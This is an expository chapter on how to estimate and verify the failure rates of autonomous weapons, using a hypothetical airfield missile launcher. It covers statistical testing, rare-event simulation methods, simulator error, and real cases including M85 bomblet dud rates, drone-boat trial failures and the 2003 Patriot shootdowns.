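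A popular shortcut is to use a "reliability growth model". Developers test a program until it fails, repair it and test again, then use the model to predict the latest version's failure rate from the trend. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion requirement after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. That estimate also assumes the trend continues far beyond the six repairs observed.

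Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing would take about 16 months. They doubt that this helps with real-time systems, but it may apply to part of the launcher. Its decision software could process 15 million recorded tracks in about 17 days at the same speed. Checking the answers would be easy, because the right answer for a friendly or civilian track is always to hold fire. Obtaining 15 million realistic tracks is the hard part, so developers use simulated ones.

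According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

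American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that driverless cars are at least as safe would take about 300 million test miles without a fatal crash. Showing that they are slightly safer would take many more, because the test would have to distinguish between two similar rates. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) found that clear statistical evidence of safety would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. They concluded that developers need new ways to demonstrate safety and that regulations need to be adaptive.

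More common failures take less testing to measure. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop estimated from the RAND graph that comparing crash rates would take about a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year. Martyn Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this holds only if the miles are driven "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human-driven fleet.

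His condition is hard to meet for the launcher. Developers of machine-learning systems sometimes run them in "shadow mode", in which the software makes decisions but nothing acts on them. An owner could put 50 launchers without missiles beside 50 airports that each handle 1,000 flights a day, and collect 15 million tracks in 300 days. Nearly all would come from airliners on schedule with working transponders. The danger comes from the 1,000 tracks a year of aircraft that are damaged, off course or silent, and peacetime airports produce very few of those.

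Testers need fewer tracks if they concentrate on the difficult ones. The launcher must fail on no more than one in 100,000 of these, which testers could show with about 300,000 tracks without a failure instead of 15 million. This works only if routine flights add no risk. The developer would need a separate reason to believe that, such as a simple interlock that blocks any launch at an aircraft with a valid transponder reply.

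### Trials that resemble each other

The formula also assumes that the tracks are independent. Suppose the 1,500 tracks came from 30 sorties of 50 tracks each. Within a sortie, the weather, radar site and flight paths hardly change, so a launcher that handles the first track correctly will probably handle the other 49 correctly too. Those 49 add less evidence than 49 tracks from different days.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They divide the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. With 50 tracks per sortie and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 10.8. The 1,500 tracks then provide about as much information as 139 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.2% to about 2%. At that rate the fleet would make over 1,000 wrong engagements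 a year.

Making the sorties longer helps little. If each of the 30 sorties had 500 tracks, the 15,000 tracks would be worth only about 149 independent ones. Spreading the original 1,500 tracks over 150 sorties of ten would make them worth about 536 and lower the bound to roughly 0.6%. A test planner with a fixed budget should therefore pay for more days, sites and types of weather before paying for more tracks per day.

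The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and a test without a failure can't provide a better estimate. If every result is "no launch", the results don't vary, so there is no correlation to measure. Testers can instead look at something that does vary, such as the threat score the computer gives each track. If all the scores in a sortie rise on a humid day, the tracks in that sortie are not independent.

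The formula is also rough, because it describes the precision of averages rather than the chance of seeing no failures. A model in which the failure probability varies between sorties gives a bound of about 0.9% for the same correlation. But if a fault affects either every track in a sortie or none, the test amounts to 30 trials and the bound is 9.5%. The F-22's date line fault was like this, and any number of flights on one side of the line would have counted as a single trial for it.

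### When earlier trials still count

Butler and Finelli treat a repaired program as a new program. Under that rule, if the developer changes the launcher's software after track 1,000, only the last 500 tracks count, and the bound rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. This is the safe default, but it can discard useful evidence, because some changes, such as a new menu on the crew's display, may have no effect on when the computer fires.

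The developer can still count the earlier trials as evidence if it can show that the change doesn't affect the firing decision. This is plausible when the display runs on a separate computer that only receives data. It is less plausible when the display and the firing software share a processor and memory, because a slow display could delay the identification of a track.

Testers can also run the new version on recordings of the old trials. If they saved the raw radar and transponder signals from all 1,500 tracks, they can check within minutes whether the new version also holds fire on every one. Recordings of the computer's conclusions are much less useful, since the update may have changed how the computer reaches them. Even raw recordings are incomplete if the new software would have pointed the radar somewhere else or queried a transponder at a different moment.

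For a retrained neural network, replaying the test recordings is close to essential, and the developer must also keep them out of the training data. If the network has learned from those 1,500 tracks, the fact that it holds fire on them again is very weak evidence that it will hold fire on the next 1,500.

A run of tests without a failure is weaker evidence if the developer made several attempts before achieving it. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of the launcher's software in turn, each with a failure probability of one in 100, and restarts the count after every failure. Each version has about a 5% chance of completing 299 tracks without a failure, so the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 40%. A report on that version alone would show no failures, so an assessor should ask for the results of every test series, including those for abandoned versions.

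US policy is moving towards more frequent changes. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), GAO, the congressional watchdog, criticised the Pentagon for policies that mostly don't require iterative testing in its largest acquisition programmes. GAO made 13 recommendations, including involving testers earlier, getting regular feedback from users and using digital twins, which are computer models of a particular system. The Pentagon fully accepted seven, and in March 2026 it and the services were still planning the policy changes. The Navy rejected a recommendation to require testers to plan for continuous user feedback.

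Testing in short cycles probably finds faults earlier, as GAO says, but it also divides the trials among many versions. If each of ten versions is tested on 150 tracks without a failure, the upper bound on the latest version's failure rate is about 2%, unless the developer can show that the results from earlier versions still apply to it.

### An operational profile that the enemy can change

A bound also applies only to the mix of situations in the test. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, by Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), accounts for this explicitly by estimating how often a classifier errs in each small region of possible inputs, then weighting each estimate by how often such inputs occur in use (the operational profile). The team, which includes researchers from Britain's defence laboratory, tried the method on simulated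 underwater vehicles and physical ground vehicles. An earlier version, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, notes that ordinary accuracy testing assumes that the test set represents the operational profile, "which is rarely the case".

Someone can measure an underwater survey vehicle's operational profile, but the launcher's profile depends on the enemy. Suppose the launcher fails on one in 1,000 of the tracks where a hostile drone crosses the path of a friendly aircraft, and never fails otherwise. If such crossings make up one track in 1,000, the overall failure probability is one in a million. The 1,500 test tracks would contain only one or two crossings, and the launcher would almost certainly pass.

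Now suppose the enemy learns of the launcher's weakness and sends cheap drones across the return route all day. If half of all friendly tracks then involve a crossing, the failure probability rises to one in 2,000, and the fleet makes 25 wrong engagements a year, even though the software has not changed since the test. Testers could not have predicted this from any fixed operational profile, because the enemy changed how often crossings occur after learning of the weakness.

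For situations the enemy can create at will, testers should therefore estimate the probability of failure within the situation, regardless of how common the situation is today. For example, 299 clean crossings on separate occasions would show that the launcher fails on fewer than one in 100 of them. Separate estimates also help with natural variation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that a single failure probability with independent trials is rarely adequate for machine-learning components. They divide operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night with strong wind, and estimate the failure probability for each. When they tested this approach on software that detects people in road images, it revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single overall figure had hidden.

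The disadvantage is that each combination of conditions gets few tracks. Eight yes-or-no conditions produce 256 combinations, so 1,500 tracks would average about six per combination. Six tracks without a failure give an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. Testers therefore have to decide which conditions matter, and the scenarios from the hazard analysis are a reasonable guide.

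Testers can also hire a red team to play the enemy and reward it for making the launcher fire at the wrong aircraft. If every attempt fails, the rule of three doesn't give a valid bound on the failure rate, because the attempts weren't a random sample. A real enemy may also have more time, captured equipment or a better idea. Red-team tests are most informative when the team succeeds, because the developer then has a specific weakness to repair.

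### Test and combat results for the M85

Cluster munitions offer a rare chance to compare test results with results in war. The M85, which is not an autonomous weapon, is a bomblet that artillery shells scatter over a target, typically 49 to a shell. A bomblet that fails to explode, called a dud, may kill a civilian or a deminer long after the battle. To prevent this, the M85 has a self-destruct device that should set it off if the main fuze doesn't.

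According to Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance organisation, producers of self-destructing bomblets convinced Norway and many other countries to buy them by presenting tests with dud rates as low as 1%. British commanders who used the M85, one of these bomblets, in Iraq in 2003 assumed a dud rate of 0.74%. In 2006 Norway ran an unusually large trial of its own stock, using 192 shells containing 9,408 bomblets, of which 104 (1.11%) were duds. If the bomblets had failed independently of each other, the 95% upper bound on the dud rate would be about 1.3%.

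King and colleagues then examined places in southern Lebanon where Israel had fired M85s in 2006. At three sites they could work out how many bomblets had landed, and the dud rates were at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. These are roughly nine to eleven times the rate in the Norwegian trial.

The Lebanon figures have weaknesses. Israel hadn't released its firing data, so the researchers inferred the number of shells from debris. They learned of the sites only from reports of unexploded bomblets, so the sample omits strikes that left no duds. They also say they didn't set out to calculate an average for the whole war. At another site, a clearance group roughly estimated a dud rate of only 1.5 to 3%, though it expected a fuller search to find more duds. A UN official in Lebanon put the average at "at least 6 percent", according to the news report *Lebanon*.

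Selection probably makes 10% too high as an average, but it can't easily explain the results if the claimed rate of 1% is correct. At that rate, a shell with 49 bomblets that fail independently would leave five or more duds only about once in 7,500 firings. The researchers also excluded duds from shells that had opened too low or not at all, which removed 43 duds from three shells at one site alone.

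The trial was misleading mainly because its conditions were too easy. The bomblets fell on flat, hard gravel, which is ideal for impact fuzes. Norway's guns also fired with less force than some other armies' longer-barrelled guns can. In the trial, the dud rate was 0.92% with the weaker propellant charge and 1.47% with the stronger one, since a faster shell spins faster and puts more stress on the bomblets. The bomblets found in Lebanon were also six or seven years older than the Norwegian ones. Yet conditions in Lebanon were not very harsh either, since the ground was mostly hard, the weather was good, and the gun crews were professionals under little fire.

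The result for the self-destruct device is the most relevant to autonomous weapons. The main fuze worked so well on gravel that only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets tested this backup, which failed in nine cases, or about a quarter. The large trial therefore included only a very small test of the part that mattered most in soft soil or olive trees. Tests of the launcher's hold-fire button could have the same problem. If the computer never orders a wrong launch during the tests, 1,500 clean tracks provide no evidence that the crew could stop one.

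Norwegian People's Aid republished the study in September 2025, after Lithuania left the treaty that bans cluster munitions. In the *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), the organisation's secretary general rejects claims that any bomblet can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. Norwegian People's Aid campaigns against these weapons, so an assessor should read its general claims with some caution. The study's comparison is harder to dismiss, because Norway's defence research establishment co-wrote the study and the trial data came from Norway's army.

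### Trial failures of autonomous boats and counter-drone systems

Newer weapons also fail in trials, and some of these failures became public in 2025. The best-known account is The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), about the American defence company Anduril. A passage quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* describes a Navy exercise with drone boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software. The exercise went wrong, and personnel towed boats to shore through the night until nine in the morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

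OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists further problems at the company, including drone crashes, vulnerability to electronic warfare and a fire caused by a counter-drone system.

TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, based on Reuters reporting, describes a test off California involving two drone boats, one built by Saronic and the other by BlackSea Technologies. One stalled, and the other ran into it and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water. A person with direct knowledge blamed both incidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.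 The Pentagon paused a contract with one such supplier, L3Harris, which said it stood behind the safety of its product.

The admission in the Journal's headline fits a common defence of such results, that trials exist to find faults and a company that tests hard will find more. This is fair, because a maker with no known failures may have a better weapon, or it may have run fewer and easier trials. But finding faults early only helps if someone fixes them, so the defence is weaker when sailors report that known safety problems are continuing.

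None of these reports describes a wrong engagement, so the count for that failure is still zero. They also omit the number of successful trials, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. But they identify specific faults to look for in similar weapons. The BlackSea incidents, for example, are a reason to test what happens when one company's software loses contact with another company's boat.

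Failures of this kind can also distort a zero count. Suppose the launcher's computer freezes in five of its 30 test sorties and the testers record those sorties as "no test". They can't tell whether the launcher would have fired at the tracks that passed while its computer was frozen, so they are right to leave those tracks out of the 1,500. But whatever froze the computer, such as heavy traffic or jamming, may also make it misidentify aircraft. The 1,500 tracks would then come disproportionately from easy conditions, and the bound would be too optimistic for difficult ones.

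Weather can have the same effect. Minval Politika's *Стало известно о провале армии США в тестировании военных технологий с ИИ* relays a Wall Street Journal report on a ten-day US Army exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. At temperatures close to 43°C, servers overheated and batteries ran down and wouldn't recharge. To save power and avoid losing drones, soldiers flew them only at limited times and for no more than half their maximum endurance. AI tools sped up intelligence analysis and target selection, but the drones spent so little time in the air that the exercise produced few demands in the heat that was causing these problems.

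## Searching for rare failures in simulation

A simulator can test the hypothetical launcher against 15 million friendly tracks without flying any real aircraft. In this method, called Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst draws a random situation from the operational profile for each run, including the flight path, weather, transponder state and radar noise, and feeds it to the launcher's decision software. The share of runs that end in a launch command estimates the failure probability per track.

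### The cost of plain random simulation

Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, give a formula for the number of runs. If p is the failure probability and δ is the relative error of the estimate, the analyst needs about

N = 1 / (p × δ²)

For the launcher's target of 2 in 10 million and an error of 10%, N is 500 million runs. These would produce about 100 failures, and the 10% is the chance variation in that count.

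The accuracy of plain simulation doesn't depend on how many random quantities there are or how many separate ways the weapon can fail. The faster methods lose some of this robustness.

Whether 500 million runs are too many depends on how fast the simulator is. At a tenth of a second per run, one computer would need 19 months and 1,000 computers would need 14 hours. Detailed simulators are slower. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,000 simulated runs of a self-driving truck took 26 hours, or about 47 seconds per run. At that speed and the paper's quoted price of $1.20 per machine-hour, 500 million runs would cost about $8 million. Showing only that the launcher meets its target would take 15 million runs without a failure and cost about $240,000.

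A missile programme could pay either bill once, but it would struggle to pay $8 million for every software update, which is a good reason to look for cheaper methods.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the analyst draws dangerous situations more often than they occur in use and corrects for this afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in the operational profile and q(x) its probability in the simulation. Each failure counts with the weight p(x)/q(x):

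estimate = (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all runs that fail

Suppose a hostile drone crosses the path of a friendly aircraft in one track in 1,000, and the launcher fires at the friendly aircraft in one crossing in 5,000 and at no other time. Its failure probability is then 2 in 10 million per track. If the analyst simulates a crossing in half of all runs, crossings are 500 times too common, so the analyst counts each failure as 1/500 of a failure. A million runs would produce about 100 failures, and the estimate would be 100 × (1/500) / 1,000,000, or 2 in 10 million. This is as accurate as an estimate from 500 million runs with crossings at their normal rate.

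Now suppose the launcher also fires at some damaged aircraft with silent transponders, a failure the analyst hasn't thought of. These failures add 8 in 10 million, so the true failure probability is one in a million, five times the target. The 500,000 runs without a crossing would contain 0.4 such failures on average. About two times in three, the analyst would see none and report 2 in 10 million, give or take 10%. If one did appear, it would count with a weight of 2 and raise the estimate to 2.2 in a million. The average over many studies would be correct, but a single study would most likely give an estimate that is far too low and looks precise.

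Beck and Zuev show that the ideal q would draw only failures, in proportion to how often each occurs in use. A single run would then give the exact failure probability. But specifying this q requires already knowing that probability, so analysts approximate q, often with a program that adjusts it as it finds failures.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) compared such programs on four simulated systems: an upright pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and the F-16 fighter's ground-collision system, which pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The researchers ran 10 million plain simulations of each system to get reference failure probabilities, which ranged from 2 to 7 in 100,000. They then gave each program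 50,000 runs and repeated the test ten times.

The pendulum could fall to either side. The cross-entropy method, a standard technique, learned to push it only one way, so it estimated about half the true probability. Its ten estimates agreed closely, so repeating the study would not have revealed the mistake. Another method's estimates for both aircraft systems were about 90% too low on average. The researchers' own method, which chooses each disturbance according to the current state of the system, had an average error of 6% or less on each of the four systems. In the F-16 model, it learned to distort the measured roll angle just before the pull-up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

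Published estimates of this kind for military systems are scarce, and the F-16 example is an academic model of a system that prevents crashes rather than one that selects targets. The researchers' check would also be weaker for the launcher, because ten million plain runs produced hundreds of failures in each of their systems but would produce only about two at the launcher's target failure rate.

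Missed failures also affect estimates for learned software. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on language models, warns that an estimate can collapse if the new sampling distribution rarely produces some of the important failures, even when it produces many more failures overall.

A partial remedy, called a defensive mixture, is to keep drawing a fixed share of the runs from the ordinary profile. If half the runs are ordinary, no failure can have a weight above 2. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) combined such a mixture with a formula for an upper bound on the failure probability. They found the dangerous region by fitting a fast statistical model to simulator results, a method used earlier in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*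 (2023).

The method was tested on a car braking behind another and on a small drone that had to stay within a range of heights. For the drone, a million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% from plain simulation. A check with 100 million plain runs put the true rate at about 1.37%, so the bound was correct and slightly tighter than the one from plain simulation. But the drone's failure rate was almost 70,000 times the launcher's target rate.

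The formula is much less helpful at the launcher's target of 2 in 10 million. Even if no run failed, the bound at 95% confidence would be about 8.6 times the largest possible weight, divided by the number of runs. If half the runs were ordinary, getting the bound below the target would take 86 million runs, nearly six times as many as plain simulation would need if it also produced no failures. Part of the difference arises because the formula is cautious. But only the ordinary runs protect against failures that nobody suspected, and adding runs of suspected failures does not replace them.

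### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. It needs a score that shows how close each run came to failure. For the invented launcher, this could be the threat score its computer gives each track, with a launch when the score reaches 100.

The analyst first simulates 10,000 random tracks and finds the score that the top tenth exceed, say 40. The analyst then makes small random changes to the flight paths and radar noise of those 1,000 tracks, rejecting any change that brings a score to 40 or below, to generate 10,000 tracks that all score above 40. If a tenth of the new tracks exceed 55, the probability that an ordinary track exceeds 55 is about 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 100. The analyst repeats this until the threshold reaches 100, then multiplies the shares from all the levels to estimate the probability that an ordinary track exceeds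 100.

Seven levels, each with a share of 0.1 and 10,000 runs, reach a probability of one in 10 million with about 70,000 runs. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (Zuev, Beck and colleagues, 2011) calls this version subset simulation and gives a formula for the error at each level. If the runs are independent, the error is √(0.9 / (0.1 × 10,000)), or 3%. If the levels are also independent, the seven errors combine to √7 × 3%, or about 8%. Plain simulation would need about 1.6 billion runs for the same accuracy. For the launcher's target of 2 in 10 million, the last level would have a share of 0.2 instead of 0.1.

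The 8% is a best case because tracks made by small changes to the same starting track resemble each other, so 10,000 of them provide less information than 10,000 independent tracks. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves that one version of the method gives the right answer on average, but only if each new run is an exact draw from the runs above the threshold.

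The choice of levels matters less. According to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015), the error is smallest when every level has the same probability. Zuev and colleagues found that any probability between 0.1 and 0.3 works about equally well.

The method can miss failures if the score does not rise gradually before they occur. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) points out that the standard method assumes the successive regions gradually take on the shape of the true failure region. This is plausible for a friendly aircraft descending towards the airfield, since its threat score rises as the descent gets steeper. The assumption is false when the radar swaps the labels of two aircraft, because the friendly aircraft may score 20 until the swap and 100 immediately afterwards. Tracks that almost led to a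 swap have low scores, so the analyst discards them at the first level and uses the remaining runs on steep descents. As a result, the final estimate leaves out swaps almost completely.

A neural network may have no obvious score for how close an input is to causing failure. *SCARCE* (2026) proposes learning this score from data, for systems such as image classifiers and language models. An expert then doesn't have to write the score, but an assessor still has to check whether the learned score rises before every kind of failure, including kinds missing from the data.

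### Extrapolating from near misses

Hydrologists use extreme value theory to estimate the chance of a flood higher than any on record. An assessor can similarly use tracks that came close to triggering a launch to estimate the chance of one. The method works with live or simulated tracks, and the data need not include any failures.

The theory describes what happens above a high threshold u. If F is the share of tracks that score above u, the probability that a track scores above some higher value s is about

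F × (1 + ξ(s − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ determines how quickly scores become rarer just above the threshold, and the shape ξ determines whether that rate continues at higher scores. If ξ is zero, the second factor becomes e^(−(s − u)/σ). If ξ is negative, scores have an upper limit, and if it is positive, very high scores are more common than when ξ is zero.

Mathematicians have proved that most standard continuous distributions approach this form as the threshold rises. To use this result, the assessor must assume that the threshold is high enough, that the tracks are independent and come from one operational profile, and that the pattern just above the threshold continues up to the level that triggers a launch.

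Suppose 100 of 10,000 tracks score above 60, σ is 4 and the launcher fires at 100.

| Shape ξ | Probability that a track reaches 100 |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | about 4.5 in 10 million |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 100,000 |

With 100 scores above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data can't reliably distinguish these three cases. In one, the launcher never fires at a friendly aircraft, and in another, the fleet does so about once every two years. A million tracks would reduce the standard error to about 0.01, but the extrapolation would still leave out label swaps, which produce no near misses. An assessor should therefore treat a high estimate from this method as a warning but take little comfort from a low one.

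### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to a failure but does not estimate the overall probability of failure. A search program controls the random events in a simulator, such as gusts of wind or another pilot's turns. For each event, it receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the event's probability. It also receives a bonus if the run ends in failure, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the failure was missed if the run ends safely. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable path to a failure earns the highest total. Without the logarithm term, the program might find only absurd failures, such as one that requires ten improbable gusts in a row.

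*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US aviation regulator was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS. The researchers received only a compiled program and could not see its internal state. They therefore controlled the simulator's random number generator, which let them replay any sequence of events exactly.

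The starting positions for encounters between two aircraft came from a statistical model of US radar data. The simulated sensors had no errors. Pilots always followed instructions, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. A failure was a near mid-air collision, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. In several cases, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the pilot began to climb when already below the other aircraft. In some encounters with three aircraft, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and ACAS X instructed all three to climb at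 the same rate, so they stayed level with each other as they converged. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it, which is good evidence that the method finds real problems.

The 18 in 100 is not a failure probability, because the starting positions were ones likely to lead to a near-collision and the program tried 2,000 sequences of events for each. Lee and colleagues also report a conventional simulation of about 6 million encounters, in which a later version of ACAS X had near-collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000.

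The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side to find encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 on which only TCAS did. The launcher's developer could compare two software versions the same way, looking for tracks on which the update fires and the old version does not.

Warner and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while sensor noise distorts the truck's estimate of its position. In 2,000 random runs, the commercial planner had no collisions, while a simple driver model common in research crashed in 40% of runs. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions in about 95% of 300 runs with the commercial planner, but they tended to follow a single pattern. The researchers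 also trained a diffusion model, the kind of program behind many image generators, to produce dangerous noise. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and resulted from noise that was much more likely to occur. By the researchers' braking criterion, four of the nine were unavoidable and the planner was at fault in the other five.

Neither method estimated how often the truck would crash. The 2,000 random runs without a collision give the best available figure, an upper bound of about 0.15% on the crash rate for that scenario and noise model. The searches are more useful for guiding repairs. The researchers grouped the failures from stress testing into three patterns and found that errors in distance along the road mattered more than errors to the side.

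A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret, because the program may have missed one or there may be none. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a 2025 review, concludes that neither stress testing nor probability estimation guarantees performance, since neither necessarily covers every scenario. For the launcher, it makes sense to search first, use any failures found to choose q for importance sampling, and keep a share of ordinary runs.

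### Errors in the simulator

If the simulator is inaccurate, all of these methods can give a precise answer that is wrong for the real weapon. The probability of a rare failure is especially sensitive to small errors in the sensor model. Suppose the launcher fires at a friendly aircraft whenever the radar's error exceeds a certain threshold, and the errors follow a normal distribution. If the simulated failure probability is 2 in 10 million, the threshold is about 5.07 simulated standard deviations. If the real standard deviation is 10% larger than the simulated one, the real failure probability is about ten times higher.

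Testers can measure a standard deviation to within 10% from about 200 independent readings. But those readings provide almost no evidence on whether errors five standard deviations from the average follow the same curve as smaller ones, because such large errors should appear only once in millions of readings. Jamming, rain or a reflection from a hangar could make them far more common. Better sampling inside the simulator can't supply the missing real data on these errors.

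Warner and colleagues assumed that the noise in the truck's sensors was at the limit of a safety specification instead of measuring it. They argue that a real sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe. This is a sensible precaution if the specification covers everything that matters about the noise. A limit on the typical size of errors may not be enough, because a small error that persists in one direction for five seconds can be more dangerous than larger errors that cancel out.

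Beck and Zuev describe how an analyst can include such uncertainty by treating the simulator's uncertain settings as random quantities too and averaging the failure probability over them. In the radar example, if the real standard deviation is equally likely to match the simulated one or to be 10% larger, the average failure probability is about 1.1 in a million, more than five times the original estimate. This method accounts only for uncertainties the analyst has thought to include.

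A simulator can also leave out a whole type of failure. If its programmers gave every track a permanent and correct label, no number of runs will produce a label swap. If every simulated day begins with a restarted computer, the analyst will never see a fault like the clock drift in the Patriot battery at Dhahran. A neural network may also respond to details of simulated radar signals that real signals lack. A network trained in the same simulator will probably perform better there than in the field.

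The simulated operational profile also doesn't account for an enemy who deliberately makes dangerous situations more common. With importance sampling, the analyst can calculate the effect by reweighting the existing runs. In the example with one failure in 5,000 crossings, if the enemy put a drone in the path of half of all friendly aircraft, the failure probability would rise from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000.

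Adaptive stress testing can imitate an opponent more directly, but its usual reward favors likely events, and an enemy doesn't choose tactics because they were common in the past. For events the enemy controls, such as the path of a drone or the timing of jamming, the analyst should replace the reward for likelihood with limits on what the enemy can physically do. Radar noise and the actions of friendly pilots should keep their probabilities. The search will then favor tactics that need little luck, though an enemy may still have equipment or ideas that the simulator leaves out.

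### What live trials can confirm

Testers can use live trials to check the simulator in conditions common enough to observe. They can recreate each of the 1,500 trial tracks in the simulator and compare the real and simulated threat scores. If the real scores are consistently higher, the simulator underestimates the risk even for ordinary traffic.

Live tracks can check only the first few levels used in multilevel splitting. Among 1,500 live tracks, about 150 should exceed the first threshold, 15 the second and one or two the third. The comparison is therefore good for the first level, rough for the second and almost useless for the third. The last four levels, which reduce the estimate from one in 1,000 to 2 in 10 million, depend almost entirely on the simulator. If the probability of reaching each of those four levels from the one before were twice as high in reality as in the simulator,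 the true failure probability would be 16 times the estimate.

Testers can also check the simulator's predictions by staging the failures it predicts. Suppose a search finds that the launcher fires in one out of five passes when a drone crosses close behind a friendly aircraft at a certain angle. The testers remove the missiles and fly 20 such passes, using a second drone in place of the aircraft. If the launcher's computer never orders a launch, the prediction is probably wrong, because a correct prediction would give that result only about 1% of the time. If it orders four launches, the simulator has passed a demanding test. Twenty passes are enough because the failure is common in the staged situation, even if that situation is rare in use.

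Staged trials can't establish how often a staged situation will occur in war. They are also better at exposing the simulator's false alarms than its omissions, because testers can only stage failures that the simulator produced. To look for omissions, testers should investigate every live track that the simulator fails to reproduce, especially those with an unexpectedly high threat score. They should also withhold some trials from the simulator's developers, just as they keep test recordings out of a neural network's training data.

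Independent testers need access to the simulator to search for rare failures, and the contractor usually builds it. GAO considers such access a leading practice. In May 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered staff cuts at the office that oversees operational testing, and a November memorandum called for less test oversight. Faster testing may well get weapons to troops sooner, but with fewer independent testers, there may be nobody to check a contractor's simulator closely.

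A simulation can support a claim such as "for this software version, this simulator and this operational profile, the failure probability per track is below 2 in 10 million at 95% confidence". *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a certification company that worked on the method of Dietrich and colleagues, says such results hold only if the simulator reflects the real system well enough, the operational profile is appropriate and the statistical assumptions are correct. The 95% confidence level covers only chance variation between runs. The probability that the simulator is wrong in some important way is usually far greater than 2 in 10 million, and the safety argument has to account for it separately.

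## Estimates from older weapons, components and experts

When engineers can't test a new system enough to measure its failure probability, they can estimate it from other evidence. For the hypothetical launcher guarding an airfield, an assessor could use an older weapon's failure rate, calculate one from the failure rates of the launcher's parts, or ask experts. Engineers have used all three methods on dangerous systems before, so there is some evidence of how far to trust them.

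### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a battery fired at a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. About ten days later a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the computer reported a ballistic missile.

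Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, where a person must authorise each launch, or in automatic mode, where the system fires unless a person stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was built to operate at the edge of space in the first minutes of a nuclear war, where a friendly aircraft was unlikely to be in the way. Hawley, an Army psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, and his early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use that mode. In the 1991 Gulf War they used it against Scud missiles, which leave people too little time to take part in each decision, and the Army came to rely on it.

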